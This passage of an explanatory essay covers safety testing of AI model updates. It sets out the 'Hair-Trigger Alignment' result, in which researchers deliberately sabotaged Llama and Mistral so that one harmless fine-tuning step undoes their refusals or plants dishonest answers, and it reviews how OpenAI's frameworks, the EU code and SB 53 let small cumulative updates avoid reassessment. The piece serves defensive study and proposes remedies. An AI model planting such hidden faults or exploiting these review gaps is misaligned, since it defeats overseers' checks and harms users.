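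A developer can also choose a period between 5 and 90 days. Each extra day allows another 100 harmful replies from the known fault. The larger new fault would cause 100,000 before anyone noticed it, so another day of testing prevents more harmful replies on average than it allows if it reduces the chance of that fault by more than 0.1 percentage points. For the smaller fault, the reduction has to be more than 1 percentage point. The first few days of testing will often achieve this, but by the sixtieth day the remaining checks may find very little.

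The developer can also reduce the harm while it tests. If a classifier blocks 80 per cent of the harmful replies from day 5, the known fault causes 500 harmful replies before then and 20 a day for the next 85 days, or 2,200 in total. That is far fewer than with either the slow fix alone or the quick fix with the larger new fault, provided that the classifier doesn't cause much harm of its own. If faster monitoring lets the developer notice the larger new fault and withdraw the quick fix after 2 days instead of 10, the expected total for the quick fix falls from 10,500 to 2,500.

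Expected values also don't show how uneven the outcomes are. In nine cases out of ten the quick fix leads to 500 harmful replies, but in the tenth it leads to 100,500. A developer might reasonably accept a somewhat higher average to avoid the worst case, especially if the new fault could help someone build a weapon. As with negative flips, some replies matter far more than others, so the developer has to weight them by severity before calculating the average.

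The hardest number to find is p, because no developer has published how often its quick corrections add a serious fault, and the four release cases aren't a random sample. A developer could estimate p from its own record by counting the updates it later had to repair or withdraw, though this would leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

This argument supports quick fixes for known faults, not quick releases in general. OpenAI's sources in 2025 blamed competition for the short testing of o3, not an urgent need to repair the previous model. Delaying a new model can still deprive users of benefits, such as better medical answers, but this is a different trade-off from delaying the repair of a known fault. Developers should release safety fixes separately from product changes, because only the fixes justify the hurry.

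### Why a tested model can fail after its next update

However long a developer tests a model, the results apply to that version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that tests of a model's outputs alone can't guarantee its behaviour after further training.

The theorem concerns a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a request and an answer that the model must never give to it. A model passes if it gives none of those answers. It is robust to a set of update data if it still passes after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step. For any forbidden pairs and update data that meet some mild technical conditions, two models can give identical outputs to every input and yet differ in robustness, so no amount of questioning before the update can tell them apart.

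A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output for input x is w₂ × w₁ × x. Both models below output 1 when x is 1. Each then takes one training step of size 0.1 on an example where x is 1 and the right output is 0.9. The error is 0.1, and the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight.

| | w₁ and w₂ before | Output before | w₁ and w₂ after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
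| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Model A moves slightly towards the right answer. Model B overshoots and its output falls to zero, because its large first weight makes the second weight change too much. Nobody could have found this difference by questioning the two models beforehand.

In a real network, Bakman and colleagues multiply one layer's weight matrix by a matrix A and the next layer's by the inverse of A, which leaves every output unchanged. They can choose A so that a training step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer to some other request. The more hidden units the layer has, the more forbidden answers they can plant.

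The proof assumes that the network ends in two linear layers and that everything before them is frozen during the update. It also assumes that the output is a single number and that training minimises the squared error, though the researchers argue that the result extends to other losses. The model must start with some error on the update data, and that data must be related, in a precise geometrical sense, to the request that produces the forbidden answer. Most importantly, the theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

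To see whether large language models could behave like this, the researchers sabotaged two of them on purpose. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests as it stood, but to answer them after one step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. These are the shares of AdvBench's harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B answered safely:

| Data used for the single update | Ordinary model | Sabotaged model |
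|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 Alpaca examples used in the sabotage | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The sabotaged model passed the test before the update and failed it almost completely afterwards, even after training on instructions it had not seen during the sabotage. The researchers hid dishonest answers and private information in the same way, and got similar results with Mistral-7B. But the method depended on the size of the step, and they could not plant a fault that a step one-tenth as large would trigger.

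The ordinary models barely changed after one step, and the researchers don't claim that standard training commonly produces such extreme fragility. They suspect milder forms, which appear after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. The earlier experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals are better evidence of an everyday risk, because nobody had sabotaged those models.

This theorem concerns predictions about later versions, so it doesn't affect a developer that tests every candidate after its last training step. It matters when somebody skips the tests because an update seems too small to do harm, or when a customer fine-tunes a model and relies on the developer's results. It also means a developer can't test a model once, even very thoroughly, and rely on that result for a year of updates.

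The developer can get some protection from trial updates by fine-tuning copies of the model on several kinds of ordinary data and rerunning the safety tests on each. But a developer who tried only school mathematics on the sabotaged Llama model would have found almost nothing wrong. Bakman and colleagues also call for tests that examine the weights as well as the outputs.

### When a changed model needs new tests

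Companies and lawmakers must decide which changes require a new assessment. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. The company can reopen an assessment if new evidence appears. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI has also kept the option of changing its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition, which the Financial Times' sources blamed for shorter tests, could therefore also lead OpenAI to change its requirements.

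In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers models released outside the company and some that only staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its risk report when post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. For its most capable models, it also has to reconsider the report at least every six months.

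Those commitments closely follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules for the most advanced models cover systemic risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

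A developer that signs the code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and another if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The code gives further post-training as an example of how a model's capabilities or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) might change materially. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

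This could slow a re-alignment cycle considerably. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations, which is too long for a five-day schedule. A new rule about crash diets would probably not trigger the requirement, because it has little to do with systemic risk, but loosening refusals about dangerous biology might well. The developer can reuse earlier results that still apply.

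The code also makes exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, including an exemption from outside evaluation. To qualify for a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
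- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

These conditions suit a model that is weaker than its predecessor. They work less well for re-alignment, which usually changes what a model is willing to do more than what it is able to do. Suppose an update makes a model answer more questions about dangerous viruses without teaching it any biology. Its capability scores will stay the same, so it meets the second condition. It fails the third only if the developer knows about the change. A developer that has tested refusals thoroughly may therefore have to disclose a problem that a less careful one never finds, though under the code developers should allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty.

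Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a transparency report before a developer releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer can supply these details without running another safety test.

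Another requirement gives the law more force. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company's framework promises new tests after a certain kind of update, skipping them could therefore break the law, though a company can limit this obligation by promising less.

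| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework | Post-training that changes capabilities, or integrations that increase risk | Revise the risk report |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Assess the risks fully, before release if the change was deliberate |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report before or at release |

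Most of the faults that re-alignment tends to cause fall outside these rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. An assistant that refuses too many harmless questions falls far short of that threshold. The European code might cover a flattering assistant, because it lists public mental health among the things developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Developers would still have to show that the risk comes from the advanced capabilities the code is concerned with.

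### How small updates could escape

All three triggers depend on the size of each change, so small updates can add up to a large one without setting off any of them, whether or not the developer intends it. The same can happen with a KL anchor or a non-inferiority margin.

Suppose a fully assessed model gives harmful help with biology in 0.10 per cent of its answers to difficult requests. Each update adds 0.02 percentage points, and the developer treats a rise of 0.05 points as material. These figures are invented too.

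| Updates since the assessment | Rate of harmful help | Rise since the last version | Rise since the assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 0.30% | 0.02 points | 0.20 points |

If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, no update reaches the limit, even though the rate has tripled after ten updates. A developer that compares each version with the assessed one would find that the third update exceeds the limit.

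Under the European code, the right comparison is probably with the assessed version, because the developer has to ask whether its case for accepting that particular model's risks still holds. But this duty starts only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think that the case has weakened, and it may not have those grounds if it has tested only the latest step.

Risk could also build up if a "similarly safe" model could become the reference for the next, because each model could be slightly riskier than the last. Read strictly, the code doesn't allow this, because a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment and a "similarly safe" model has skipped part of it. Models already on the market when the code was published in July 2025 are an exception and qualify without a full assessment. Regulators could prevent this build-up of risk by confirming the strict reading.

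The six-monthly update offers another chance to notice drift. It applies to a developer's most capable models, and the developer can skip it only if the model hasn't changed since the last report, counts as similarly safe, or will be overtaken by a more capable one within a month. But a developer with a five-day cycle could release more than 30 updates before the report was due.

SB 53 leaves more room for this problem because "existing frontier model" could mean either the last version the developer reported on or the last one it released. Ten modest modifications would together count as substantial only under the first meaning. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the state must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the meaning of "existing frontier model".

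Changes outside the weights could also escape the checks, because a developer that rewrites a system prompt or relaxes a classifier may not think of the result as a modified model, even if users receive very different answers. Under the European code, however, developers should consider safeguards and the surrounding system, so such a change could trigger a new assessment if it affected a systemic risk enough.

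Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would also make the drift much easier to measure. Detecting the rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent after one update takes about 430,000 answers from each version, by the formula for comparing separate sets of answers. Detecting the rise to 0.30 per cent after ten updates takes about 7,800, which a developer could generate in a few hours. A regulator could ask for that comparison with every update, whether or not the developer considered the change substantial.
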